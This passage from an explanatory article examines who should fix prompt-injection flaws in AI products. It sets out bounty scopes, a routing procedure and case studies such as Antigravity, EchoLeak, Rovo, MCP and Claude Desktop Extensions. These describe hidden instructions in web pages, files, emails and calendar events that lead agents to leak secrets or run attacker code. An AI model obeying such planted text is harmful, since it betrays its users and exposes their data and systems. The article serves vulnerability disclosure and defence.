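Microsoft applies the same three levels to AI. A business that subscribes to a finished assistant has much less to secure than one that builds an assistant on a rented model, and Thacker's developer column describes the second business. His provider column may also cover more than one company. CoSAI (2026), a framework from an industry coalition for AI security, separates the model provider from the company that runs the model for customers and from the AI platform provider. The distinction matters for repairs because,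 if the shop runs a downloadable model on a hosting company's servers, the company that trained the model cannot update the copy already in use.

The cloud model assigns blame well because cloud providers sell controls that their own software enforces. A customer can mark a storage folder as private, and the provider's system will then block unauthorized users every time. If the customer leaves the folder open, the customer is at fault because a working control was available.

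### The database analogy

Thacker makes the same point about databases, where a vendor can provide parameterised queries to guard against SQL injection, but the developer must use them.

Model providers can make prompt-injection attacks rarer through training, markers around untrusted text, character filters and published guidance, but they cannot rule them out. A developer who follows all of a provider's advice can still release a vulnerable product.

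This means the developer can't be held responsible for neglecting a fix that the provider had supplied. A better argument for holding the developer responsible is that the developer decided what the model could reach. David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its powers for a caller who lacks them. David C recommends reducing both the risk and the impact of such attacks. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may not be a good use for a language model. The developer is in the best position to judge this, since the provider may not know whether an application will use the model's output to write a poem or to transfer money.

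The developer also has controls that work every time, although they apply to the model's tools and not to its input. Hall (2026), in *The Rise of Agentic App Violations*, advises developers to check permissions at the tool boundary, outside the model, so that the model's output alone can never delete a file or send an email. The shop's lookup tool could return only orders that belong to the customer who filed the ticket, regardless of the ticket's text. This check is the closest counterpart to a parameterised query, and the developer has to write it.

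Permission checks are less useful when the harmful action is one the assistant is allowed to take. Suppose an assistant may reply to any email on its user's behalf, and a prompt injection in one email causes it to accept a bad contract. A simple permission check would allow the reply because the user authorised the assistant to send replies. The developer can require the user to approve each reply, but Hall warns that approval is unreliable if the screen hides the details that matter. In such cases, security depends much more on the model's resistance to prompt injection, so the provider has a larger share of the responsibility.

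### Four tests that can disagree

People who disagree about who is responsible for a finding often use different tests. They may ask who caused the flaw, who can fix it soonest, who controls the sink (the function through which the attack does harm), or whose users are harmed.

Cause is the hardest of these to apply, because a successful injection usually has several necessary causes. The attack on the shop needed a model that obeyed the ticket, a lookup tool with access to every order and a display that loaded outside images. Removing any one of them would have stopped the attack, so each company can truthfully say that the other helped cause it.

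Speed is a reason to assign the finding to the shop, which could block outside images long before the provider could retrain a model. But the quickest fix may also be the least complete. Thacker notes that an attacker who cannot use an image can try a link that carries the same data, although the victim must click it once. If the shop blocks only images, its lookup tool still reveals too much.

The application developer normally controls the sink, but not always. Suppose the shop's assistant uses a web-browsing tool that the model provider runs on its own servers, and an attacker leaks data by putting it in the web addresses the tool visits. The provider controls the sink, but the shop can stop the leak soonest by switching the tool off, and the harm falls on the shop's customers.

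The company whose users are harmed has the strongest reason to act. In this case that is the shop, which holds the customer records and would have to explain the leak. Knowing whose users are harmed is less helpful for finding who can fix the problem, because a company can be responsible to its customers for software it cannot change.

For a researcher who wants a flaw fixed, what matters most is which company controls the sink, the point where the model's output can cause harm. That company can make a fix that works even when the model misbehaves. The flaw's origin matters more when one weakness affects many products, since a fix there may protect all of them. If attackers are already using the flaw, how quickly each company can act should matter most.

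Companies draw these lines to their own advantage where they can. Microsoft's *Open Source Bounty Program* covers its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, but excludes one kind of attack on checkpoints, the files that store an agent's state. In this attack, someone who can already write to the checkpoint storage plants a file that runs code when the framework loads it. Microsoft calls this a failure of the deployment, not the framework. The exclusion is defensible if responsibility depends on control, because whoever deploys the agent decides who can write to the storage, but less so if it depends on cause, because the code that loads the file is Microsoft's.

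Microsoft made a similar distinction in a Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty for participants in a hacking event in early 2026. The bounty excluded flaws in agents that users had created with an insecure design or implementation. A business that builds its own agent on Microsoft's platform is thus in the position of an application developer, even if it writes no code.

### A routing procedure

The following procedure is a synthesis of Thacker's table and the four tests, not any company's official rule.

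1. Establish whether the attack has a security impact on someone other than the attacker. If it does not, treat it as a jailbreak or content issue and use the model provider's safety programme or feedback form. If the fault concerns the developer's own business, such as a false statement about its refunds, tell the developer.
2. Assume that the model will obey the planted instructions every time, and ask whether a permission check or an output filter would still prevent the harm. If so, send the main report to the company that should operate that check or filter, which is usually the application developer. If not, send it to the company that controls the sink, which can at least require confirmation or remove the function.
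3. Find out whether the attack survives a change of model. Some products let users choose between models, and for others a researcher can build a small imitation of the feature. If the attack works on models from several providers, the cause is probably the application's design or a weakness common to language models. If it works on only one, keep the results for that model's provider.
4. Try the same kind of input on the bare model, through the provider's developer interface, with no tools attached and a harmless instruction in place of the real one. If the model obeys, consider a separate report to the provider. If it does not, examine how the application assembles the model's input, because the developer may be pasting untrusted text into the system prompt.

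The questions about impact and missing checks determine where the main report goes. Trying the attack on a different model, and on the original model outside the application, helps show whether the provider should receive a report as well. An attack may fail on a second model only because its wording suits the first, so a failure is weak evidence that the second model is safe. Success on the original model alone doesn't settle whether to report to the provider, because every current model sometimes follows text it should treat as data, and the provider will probably close one more example as a known issue. A report is more useful to the provider if the input succeeds unusually often or takes a form that developers would not think to filter.

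The procedure assigns most findings with a security impact to application developers, who are often the least explicit about which reports they accept. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), one version of a study of 264 companies, reports that 48% of model providers mentioned AI vulnerabilities or put AI products in scope, and only 8% had no reporting channel. The companies whose policies did not discuss AI were often developers of generative AI applications. A researcher may therefore know which company should fix a flaw but not whether it accepts reports of that kind.

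### How 0DIN divides model flaws from application flaws

0DIN, which buys reports of flaws in other companies' products, sorts the flaws by their effect. Its *Program Scope* classifies a prompt injection as an application flaw if it lets an attacker read, write or execute through the application without authorisation, and as a model flaw if it changes only the model's output. 0DIN pays $1,000 to $5,000 for a read violation, $2,500 to $7,500 for a write violation and $5,000 to $15,000 for an execute violation.

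This usually agrees with the first two steps of the routing procedure. Hall, writing for 0DIN, gives an example similar to the invented shop: a support agent that changes a ticket's owner, priority or contents because of text an attacker supplied. Hall argues that the deeper fault is that the system let untrusted instructions cause a privileged change, and that the prompt by itself is not always the vulnerability.

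The division is less clear in 0DIN's formal terms, updated on 2 October 2026. 0DIN requires a model flaw to exist within the model itself and not in the software around it, yet it lists the "interpreter jailbreak" as an example. In this attack, someone bypasses the restrictions on the environment where a model runs code and executes code of their own. Those restrictions are ordinary software outside the model, and the result is unauthorised execution, so the scope page's rule would make the attack an application flaw. The classification affects the payment. An interpreter jailbreak starts at medium severity, for which the terms generally allow up to $2,500, while the lowest listed payment for an execute violation is $5,000.

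0DIN also publishes the two kinds of flaw on different timetables. Once it has reached the maker of a vulnerable application, it allows up to 120 days for a fix before publishing. It sets no deadline for a model flaw, and publishes only when it judges that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. These rules fit the view that a model flaw, unlike an application flaw, may have no owner who can fix it and no date by which it can be fixed.

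Many jailbreaks work on models from several providers, and 0DIN pays more attention to that spread than to which provider is at fault. Eddings (2026), in *0DIN Expands*, gives the formula it uses to score a jailbreak out of 10:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the share of vendors affected, and M is the share of models affected. R measures how well the technique adapts to different kinds of forbidden content, and F measures the quality of the output it obtains. All four run from 0 to 1, so V and M together account for up to four of the ten points. 0DIN does not use this formula for agents, but it considers whether a flaw affects one product, a class of products or several vendors.

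Sorting findings by effect can put the same defect in both categories. If a defect in a model lets attackers steal data from one product but only distorts a summary in another, 0DIN's rule makes it an application flaw in the first and a model flaw in the second. The rule is sound for setting a price, but it can hide that one repair to the model might fix both.

### The support assistant and four variants

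The table applies the procedure to the invented shop and to three of the variants. The remaining variant, in which one company is both provider and developer, can involve any of these findings.

| Finding | Security impact | Would a check or filter stop it? | After a change of model | On the bare model | Main report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile ticket leaks another customer's order | Yes | Yes | Probably still works | Model may obey, but has no order to leak | The shop |
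| Customer jailbreaks the shop's chatbot | No | A filter might | Varies | Usually works | Model provider's safety channel |
| Customer asks for another user's record and gets it | Yes | Yes | Still works | Cannot occur | The shop |
| Every product on one model obeys hidden characters | Depends on the product | Yes | Stops | Works | Model provider, and each developer whose users are at risk |

In the original attack, the shop could have prevented the harm in two places, even if the model always obeyed injected instructions. A narrower lookup tool could not have returned another customer's order, and a stricter display would not have contacted the attacker's server, so the shop is responsible for the finding. The shop may be right that the model should have ignored the ticket, but that doesn't justify leaving either gap open. Under 0DIN's rule this is a read violation, but 0DIN would not buy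 the finding because its scope page lists only eight applications, all from technology companies.

Suppose a customer jailbreaks the shop's public chatbot into writing an obscene story that nobody else sees. Thacker calls this "a model safety issue, not an app security issue", since most developers build on models they did not make. That is too broad when the chatbot speaks for the business. Thacker also gives the example of an airline chatbot that wrongly tells a customer they are entitled to a refund. The model provider doesn't know the airline's refund policy, but the airline can have its software fetch the correct terms or pass such questions to staff. The airline should therefore receive the report, even if it is a content issue and earns no bounty.

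When a customer asks the chatbot for another user's order and the lookup tool supplies it, the model is hardly involved. Thacker describes this as basically an insecure direct object reference, a much older type of flaw in which a website gives a record to anyone who supplies its number. Nobody has to trick the model, and a better-trained model would only hide the missing permission check. The fix is to give the assistant the same permissions as the person using it.

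Hidden characters are the most difficult case. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes "tag" characters that are invisible on screen but that some models can read. An attacker can use them to hide instructions in text that looks harmless to the person pasting it. If every product built on one model follows these instructions and products built on other models do not, the cause is that model or the way its provider prepares text for it. The provider could protect all the products at once by filtering the characters at its interface. Each developer could also remove them, and Thacker's table suggests that both companies consider doing so. The provider should therefore receive a report about the shared weakness, and any developer whose product turns it into a data leak should receive a separate one. If a researcher contacts only the developers, other products built on the model might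 remain exposed.

When one company both trains the model and builds the product, the researcher can send a single report and let the company assign it. OpenAI moves reports between its safety and security programmes. According to SecurityWeek, one Google panel reviews all rewards and pays the highest amount available under the company's abuse and security tables. A researcher who picks the wrong category therefore risks less money at Google than at a company whose programmes pay on separate scales.

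The company that makes an AI product may not be the right one to receive a report about it. Microsoft makes Copilot, but its *Copilot Bounty Program* tells researchers to report flaws in the OpenAI model directly to OpenAI. The program excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker, which implies that Microsoft still assesses those that harm another Copilot user.

Identifying which control failed can raise the reward even when it is clear who is responsible for the flaw. Under the current Copilot rules, revised in October 2026, Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for a complete report of a critical flaw classed as "inference manipulation", which includes prompt injection. The maximum rises to $12,000 if the flaw is classed as information disclosure and $20,000 if it is classed as improper access control. A report that qualifies for several awards receives the highest. Microsoft now also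 pays for flaws rated Moderate, which it did not in 2024.

### Microsoft's payments for flaws in third-party code

Microsoft pays for some flaws in code it does not own. It announced its "In Scope by Default" policy at Black Hat Europe in December 2025 (Microsoft, *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research*, 2025). The policy made any critical vulnerability with a direct and demonstrable impact on Microsoft's online services eligible for a bounty, whether the code belonged to Microsoft, another company or an open-source project. Microsoft also promised to "do whatever it takes to remediate the issue".

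The detailed conditions are narrower than the announcement. Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on 20 November 2026, a flaw in third-party software qualifies only if:

- the researcher demonstrates a qualifying security impact on a Microsoft service;
- nobody has already reported it to the affected vendor;
- no existing third-party bounty programme covers it.

The standard award for a complete report is $5,000 for a critical flaw and $2,500 for an important one, unless a specialised programme pays more. An incomplete report earns a tenth of that.

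ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reported in 2026 that the policy had brought in more than 300 extra reports and over $800,000 in awards for flaws that would not previously have qualified. That is about 4% of the more than $20 million Microsoft paid that year. The $800,000 includes awards for flaws in Microsoft's own cloud services that were previously out of scope, so it does not show how much went to third-party code.

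Under the policy, Microsoft pays for a report of a flaw in another company's code because the flaw endangers Microsoft's customers. Microsoft also takes responsibility for getting the flaw fixed, though the other company still owns the code and may be the only one that can fix it. A company that follows Microsoft's example cannot dismiss a report simply because the faulty component came from a supplier.

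Under these conditions, the order of reporting also matters. A researcher who follows Thacker's advice and reports a flaw in a supplier's component to the supplier first may lose Microsoft's award. Reporting to Microsoft first preserves the claim, but only if the supplier has no bounty programme that covers the flaw. In either case, Microsoft's safe harbour does not bind the supplier, so the researcher still needs permission to test the supplier's own systems.

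The policy changes less for language models than its name suggests. Under Microsoft's Copilot rules, flaws in the OpenAI model should be reported to OpenAI, which has its own bounty programmes. But OpenAI generally does not pay for jailbreaks, and Microsoft's guidelines do not make clear whether an external programme "covers" a type of flaw that is ineligible for its rewards. A weakness in the model that harms nobody else may therefore earn nothing from either company. If the same weakness lets an attacker read another Copilot user's files, the researcher can demonstrate an impact on a Microsoft service and has a good reason to report it to Microsoft.

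## Disputed cases: when vendors call a finding intended, known or someone else's

A company may decline to fix a flaw in its own product even when the report is valid. It usually refuses in one of four ways, and in each it concedes something to the researcher.

| Answer | The vendor concedes that | The vendor denies that |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | the product behaves as the report describes | the behaviour is a flaw |
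| Known issue | the flaw is real | the report is new |
| Accepted risk | the flaw is real and could do harm | a repair is worth its cost |
| Wrong recipient | the attack may well work | this vendor should repair the flaw |

A vendor that acknowledges a known issue may be working on a fix, but one that accepts the risk has decided not to fix it. When a vendor calls the behaviour intended, more proof that the attack works seldom changes the decision, because the vendor already agrees that it works. The researcher has a better chance if they can show that the behaviour contradicts something the vendor promised, for instance that the attack gets past a setting that should have prevented it.

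In practice, vendors combine these answers and sometimes change them. The table outlines eight findings from 2025 and 2026.

| Finding and date of report or publication | Source | Sink | Model | Application | Vendor's answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity data theft, November 2025 | Web page or source code | Browser, web-address tool or image loading | Usually Google's | Google's | Intended behaviour; known issue | Google said it was working on fixes |
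| Antigravity backdoor, November 2025 | Rules file in a project | File-editing tool | Google's | Google's | Intended behaviour; already known | Google reopened the report and filed a bug |
| Antigravity file search, January 2026 | Source code | Search tool that could run programs | Google's | Google's | Accepted as valid | Fixed 28 February 2026 |
| EchoLeak, January 2025 | Email | Web address in the assistant's reply | Probably OpenAI's | Microsoft's | Accepted as valid | Fixed by June 2025 |
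| Rovo file attack, May 2026 | Uploaded file | Tool that opens web addresses | One of several companies' | Atlassian's | A case number and thanks | No confirmed fix by 8 August 2026 |
| Rovo link attack, 2026 | Link | Image loading or web browsing | One of several companies' | Atlassian's | Accepted as valid | Fixed 8 July 2026 |
| Claude Desktop Extensions, February 2026 | Calendar event | Extension that runs commands | Anthropic's | Anthropic's, with added extensions | Outside the threat model | No fix when published |
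| Model Context Protocol, January 2026 | Configuration text | Command that starts a local program | Any | Many developers' | Intended behaviour; developers' responsibility | A caution in the documentation |

### Data theft in Google's Antigravity

On 18 November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a programming tool with an AI agent that edits code, runs commands and browses the web. Google makes both the tool and its usual model, Gemini, so it could not pass these findings to another company.

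PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack in which a user asks Antigravity's agent to follow an online guide to business software. The guide contains instructions in one-point type. The agent follows them and collects passwords and code from the user's project, adds them to a web address and has a second agent open that address in a browser.

Two of Antigravity's protections failed. The default settings stopped the agent's file reader from opening the password file, so Gemini printed the file through the command line instead. Google also limited the browser to a list of approved sites, but the default list included a public service where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it.

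PromptArmor, a security firm, did not report the attack because Google had already acknowledged the risk of data theft. Other researchers did report similar leaks. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, quotes one who had found that Antigravity could leak data by loading images and said Google "flagged my report as intended behavior". Google also published a list of known issues that earn no bounty, including data theft through indirect injection. According to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Google started the list after reports began to arrive and said on it that its team was working on fixes.

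"Known issue" is the more accurate of Google's two answers, because a company would have no reason to fix behaviour it intended. Google openly acknowledged the cause, writing that the agent is cautious with sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement" (quoted in Mindgard's *Forced Descent*, 2025).

But PromptArmor may have given up too soon. The text Mindgard quoted explicitly excludes the browser agent, though Willison understood the list to cover attacks through it. Google might therefore have accepted a report about the browser route, although PromptArmor says it also found three ways to steal data without the browser. Researchers can avoid giving up too soon by checking whether a known issue covers their finding.

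Embrace The Red describes a real example of the hidden-character problem from the previous section. Gemini and Antigravity both follow instructions written in invisible Unicode characters. Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog, first reported this to Google when its chatbot was still called Bard. He says Google has not addressed it in the model or at the developer interface, so every application built on Gemini inherits it.

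Rehberger also got Antigravity to download and run an attacker's program, whether Antigravity was using Gemini 3 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the routing procedure, success with both models points to the application's design or to a weakness common to language models.

### A report that Google closed and reopened

Mindgard, another security firm, reported a different Antigravity flaw on 19 November 2025. A project can include a file of rules for the agent to follow. Mindgard wrote rules that made the agent overwrite an Antigravity configuration file that lists programs to start. The attacker's command then ran every time Antigravity launched, even after the user had uninstalled and reinstalled it.

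Google closed the report after 48 hours as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", with a message saying that it already knew about the issue. Mindgard disagreed on three grounds, which are not equally strong:

- Google's entry on data theft does not mention permanent changes to the configuration or code that runs at every launch.
- Google's entry on code execution applies only when the user lets the agent run commands automatically, and Google asks for reports of attacks that work with this setting off. Mindgard's attack did, because it used the file-editing tool.
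- The attack is not prompt injection, because Antigravity is designed to obey a project's rules.

The second objection is the strongest, since Google had invited exactly this kind of report. The third is doubtful because a stranger may have written the project and its rules, and Google's entries cover "source code, or any other processed content".

On 25 November Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the entry on data theft from Markdown alone to "multiple vectors". Mindgard itself said the new wording still did not cover its finding. Vendors have to update such lists as they learn more, but an undated change makes it hard for a researcher to establish what the vendor had acknowledged when the report arrived. Late on 25 November, after Mindgard had published its account, Google contacted the firm through the reopened report and said it had filed a bug with the product team.

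### The file-search flaw that Google fixed

The security firm Pillar reported a flaw in Antigravity's file-search tool on 7 January 2026. The tool passes a search pattern from the model to an ordinary search program. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, explains that Antigravity did not check the pattern, so the search program could treat it as an option, including one that runs a chosen program on every file found. An attacker could plant instructions in a source file that made the agent save a harmful script and then run it by passing that option as the search pattern.

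Google accepted the report on 24 January, marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March. Pillar's original demonstration used a direct injection, which many programmes would reject if it only changed the model's answer. Google probably accepted this one because of the defect in the search tool.

One explanation for the contrast with November is that this flaw could be fixed with a specific code change, without a better model. Google could reject patterns that look like options, or insert the standard marker that separates options from search terms.

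But some of the known issues had specific fixes. Google could have removed the request-logging service from the browser's approved list by deleting one entry. It could also have added a way to require the user's approval before the agent used an MCP tool, which Antigravity lacked. Rehberger called the changes needed for a secure default setup "relatively simple bug fixes". He said he had reported some of the same flaws in May 2025 to Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed for Antigravity. Whether a fix was available therefore does not fully explain Google's answers.

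How much a fix would inconvenience users may explain more. Users don't need file search to run programs, so Google could remove that ability without making Antigravity less useful. Approval requests would slow the agent down, and blocking outside images and web addresses would disable features that people use. Deleting the logging service would barely affect users, but attackers could send the data elsewhere.

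Pillar's finding also fell outside the known issues. Lisichkin tested it with automatic commands off and with Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting, on. Secure Mode is supposed to confine the agent's commands, but the search tool ran before Secure Mode's checks applied. Google therefore had a clearly promised protection to fix, although PromptArmor's attack had also bypassed a protective setting.

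These cases are too few to separate the possible causes. Running an attacker's code is also more serious than leaking a file, and by January Google had had several weeks to organise its response to a new product. It probably helped Pillar that the problem had a self-contained fix, especially one that left users no worse off, but the settings in Pillar's test may have mattered as much.

### EchoLeak: Microsoft repairs Copilot

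In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security reported EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw in which hostile instructions arrived by email. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of the data theft through web addresses that researchers had already found possible in a dozen other products.

Microsoft treated the flaw as its own. Its official description, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, is "AI command injection in M365 Copilot". Microsoft assigned the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and rated the flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3. The record it supplied to the public vulnerability database, reproduced by GCVE, classes the flaw as injection, which means failing to neutralise special elements in output before another component uses it. That category applies equally to programs without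 a language model.

Microsoft's description of EchoLeak names only Copilot, but Copilot probably relied on an OpenAI model, since Microsoft's bounty rules send reports about the underlying model to OpenAI. If so, Microsoft, the application developer, repaired a flaw that worked through another company's model.

Microsoft took nearly five months to fix EchoLeak, which Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss said was on the "very high side" for such a flaw. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reported that Microsoft first tried to block EchoLeak's routes through the affected applications, but failed because there were so many routes and the model behaved unpredictably. Microsoft had a fix ready by April, but delayed its release after finding related flaws in May.

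Microsoft says it fully resolved the problem on its own servers before anyone was harmed. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the company said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks and that customers did not need to do anything.

### Atlassian fixes one Rovo flaw and goes quiet on another

Rovo is an AI assistant that the software company Atlassian offers for its workplace products. It can read a customer's project tickets in Jira and documents in Confluence. Atlassian names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as outside suppliers of Rovo's models, and also offers models that it hosts itself.

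PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which a user uploads a file containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo does so, but also appends ticket and document contents to an attacker's web address and opens that address. PromptArmor says this works even if the customer has switched off web search, because that setting does not remove the tool that opens search results. A user who returns to the chat later sees only the suggested changes to the tickets.

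PromptArmor reported the finding to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received thanks and a case number. It published the finding on 5 August after its follow-ups of 4 June and 29 July went unanswered. Atlassian had therefore given none of the four answers, such as calling the behaviour intended or blaming a model supplier, so PromptArmor had no argument to rebut. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, could not confirm a fix as of 8 August.

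Another security firm, Varonis, got a very different response when it reported a related flaw in Rovo through Bugcrowd. A link to Rovo could carry instructions, which Rovo would follow as soon as a signed-in user clicked it. In Varonis's demonstration, Rovo found a secret key in Confluence and put it in the address of an image on an outside server. Atlassian fixed the flaw on 8 July and paid $6,000.

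Atlassian could fix the link flaw by closing a source, because an assistant can do without links that start a chat automatically. PromptArmor's attack uses a source that Rovo has to keep, because users want it to read files. Atlassian would have to restrict the sink instead, for instance by preventing Rovo from opening an address that the model has assembled itself. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks after the July fix, which suggests that Atlassian had closed the link source but had not restricted this sink.

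The Hacker News points out that Rovo reads only what its user may read. Both attacks send that permitted data to someone else, so a stricter permission check would not have stopped them. The routing procedure still sends the report to Atlassian, because Atlassian controls the tool that opens web addresses, and that tool would remain in place if the model supplier changed.

### A protocol dispute: who should check the command?

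The widest disagreement over ownership in 2026 concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created. An application can start an MCP tool on its own computer by passing a command to one of the protocol's official software libraries. The security firm OX found that these libraries run any command they receive, even one that does not start an MCP tool. An application that lets outsiders influence the command can therefore give them control of the computer.

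Prompt injection is one way an attacker can influence which command an AI product runs. In OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a hostile website makes the programming assistant Windsurf add an entry to its MCP configuration, and Windsurf runs the attacker's command without asking the user. In other products, an attacker could type the command into a settings page.

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and sent more than 30 reports to companies and projects that use MCP. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical account by the developer of a rival tool, records several replies about the same underlying behaviour. Anthropic said that running the command was an explicit part of the design and added, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building AI applications, said "the application author" was responsible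 for checking untrusted input. Google's Gemini CLI team called the problem a known issue and did not plan to fix it soon. Cursor called the behaviour intended because a user has to accept the change to the configuration file.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* supports Anthropic's position. It accepts injection bugs in the official libraries as vulnerabilities, but states that this way of starting a local tool "is not a sandbox". Someone who runs a hostile program has already given it control, and developers who want to confine it must do so themselves. OX's own code samples also partly support Anthropic. They label a command fixed by the developer as intended use and a command taken from a user as "bad practice", and the application developer chooses between them.

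OX replies that developers will keep making insecure choices. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers said in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain commands as a safeguard, but OX got past the filter by hiding its own command in the arguments of an allowed one. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, one change to the official libraries would protect every product built on them.

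OX suggested two such changes: a fixed list of permitted commands, or a flag that a developer must set before running an arbitrary one. The list would have stopped many of the attacks, but it would also restrict a protocol meant to start any tool. The flag would be less disruptive but weaker. A library receives only the finished command and cannot distinguish a developer's command from an attacker's, so nearly every developer might have to set the flag, and many would do so out of habit.

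Anthropic has the better case on who caused each exposure, because some application developers, including those of LiteLLM and DocsGPT, were able to patch their own products. OX makes the stronger argument about where a single repair would do the most good. Anthropic changed only the documentation, adding advice to use such local connections with caution.

Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic had donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, a month before OX contacted the company. Anthropic's quoted reply still defended the design on its merits and did not refer OX to the new owner.

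OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* says that all the programming assistants tested except Windsurf asked the user for at least one click before changing the configuration. The makers of the other assistants treated that click as consent and so did not count the attack as a vulnerability, even though the user might not know what the change contained. Only the Windsurf flaw received a CVE identifier.

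### The argument that a warning shifts the risk to the user

Anthropic relied more directly on consent in a dispute over Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect its desktop assistant to other software. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who asks Claude to check recent calendar events and "take care of it". One event contains instructions to download and run code. Claude passes the instructions to another extension, which can run any command on the computer.

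Anthropic told LayerX, a security firm, that a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. An Anthropic spokesperson said the attack works only if the victim has deliberately installed both tools involved and allowed them to run without asking for permission. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) also quotes Anthropic as saying that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices".

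LayerX rated the flaw 10 out of 10, a CVSS score reserved for attacks that require no action from the victim. That seems too high for an attack in which the victim has to ask Claude to act on the calendar. But a lower score would not mean the user is responsible. The user is responsible only if the vendor told them about the risk, they understood it, and they could have prevented the harm.

Vendors usually satisfy the first condition only in part. Google warns new Antigravity users about data theft, and it asks them whether they trust a project before the agent will work on it. According to Mindgard, the trust prompt covers data theft and data loss but not the possibility that an attacker's code will run on the computer, so a user who agrees to it hasn't accepted that risk.

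It is harder to establish whether a user understood the risk. A programmer may know that web pages can contain hostile instructions but have no reason to suspect a particular guide, especially if the instructions are in tiny type or invisible characters. Protective settings can also mislead users. Someone who had barred Antigravity's agent from ignored files, or switched off Rovo's web search, could reasonably expect the setting to work. In the calendar case, a user might accept the risk of each extension separately without realising that Claude could pass text from one to the other.

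The third condition fails most clearly when agents run unattended. Antigravity's Agent Manager lets a user start several agents and check on them later. The recommended settings also let the agent decide when to ask for approval, so a hijacked agent may never ask. PromptArmor considers it "extremely implausible" that users will review every action when agents run this way. Users could refuse to trust the project, but Mindgard found that the agent then cannot do anything.

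Anthropic's argument is stronger here, because if users had to install a tool that runs commands and then turn off its approval requests, they had two chances to prevent the attack. However, Roy Paz of LayerX said that the rival assistants he tested ask before going beyond the user's explicit request, so Anthropic could have offered a safer default.

Vendors and their defenders reply that an agent that asks for approval at every step is useless. Google recommends Antigravity's default mode as "a good balance" between the agent's decisions and the user's approval. Roy Ben Alta, a former director of AI at Meta, told CSO Online that autonomous agents are meant to chain actions together, and that businesses should control how they deploy them. A commenter on the forum Hacker News went further, writing that with a user interaction at every turn, "you are essentially not doing agentic AI anymore".

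This is a good argument against constant approval requests, but it weakens the case for blaming the user. If an agent is valuable because nobody has to watch it, the vendor cannot also expect the user to catch its mistakes. Instead of relying only on approval requests, a vendor can also use a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach whether or not anyone is watching, though it also prevents some legitimate work. Rock Lambros, head of the security firm RockCyber, pointed out that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code but released Desktop Extensions without one.

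Some precautions work even when users are not paying attention. Willison recommends giving coding agents only passwords and keys for test accounts with strict spending limits. This reduces the damage from a stolen key, but it does not protect the source code, which the agent must read to do its job.

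## Showing that a finding is real when it works only some of the time

In most of the disputes above, the vendor accepted that the attack worked. Many reports fail earlier, when a reviewer follows the steps and the model ignores the planted instructions. Piao and colleagues found that some companies exclude AI flaws for this reason. Researchers can answer the objection by counting their attempts and recording the conditions, as long as they make enough attempts for the count to be meaningful.

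### Why the same input gives different results

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. One different token can change everything the model writes afterwards, so an assistant may obey a hostile email on one run and summarise it on the next.

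In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Llama 2-7B, a small open model. They sent it 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak, at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running models. The model gave no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but when they sent each one 100 times, an automated grader found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests.

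Repetition measures this randomness, but other causes of variation change the conditions of the test:

- **Related models and updates.** Google found that closely related models can respond differently to the same input, and that an issue may disappear and reappear as training changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that 2.0% of attacks in one test succeeded within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.
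- **System prompts.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the chatbot's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.
- **Account settings.** Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic relaxes some of its safeguards for vetted customers. A researcher and a reviewer with different access could therefore get different results.
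- **Conversation history.** An attacker rarely knows what the user and the assistant have already discussed. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the company describes testing each injection on a varied set of conversation histories for this reason.

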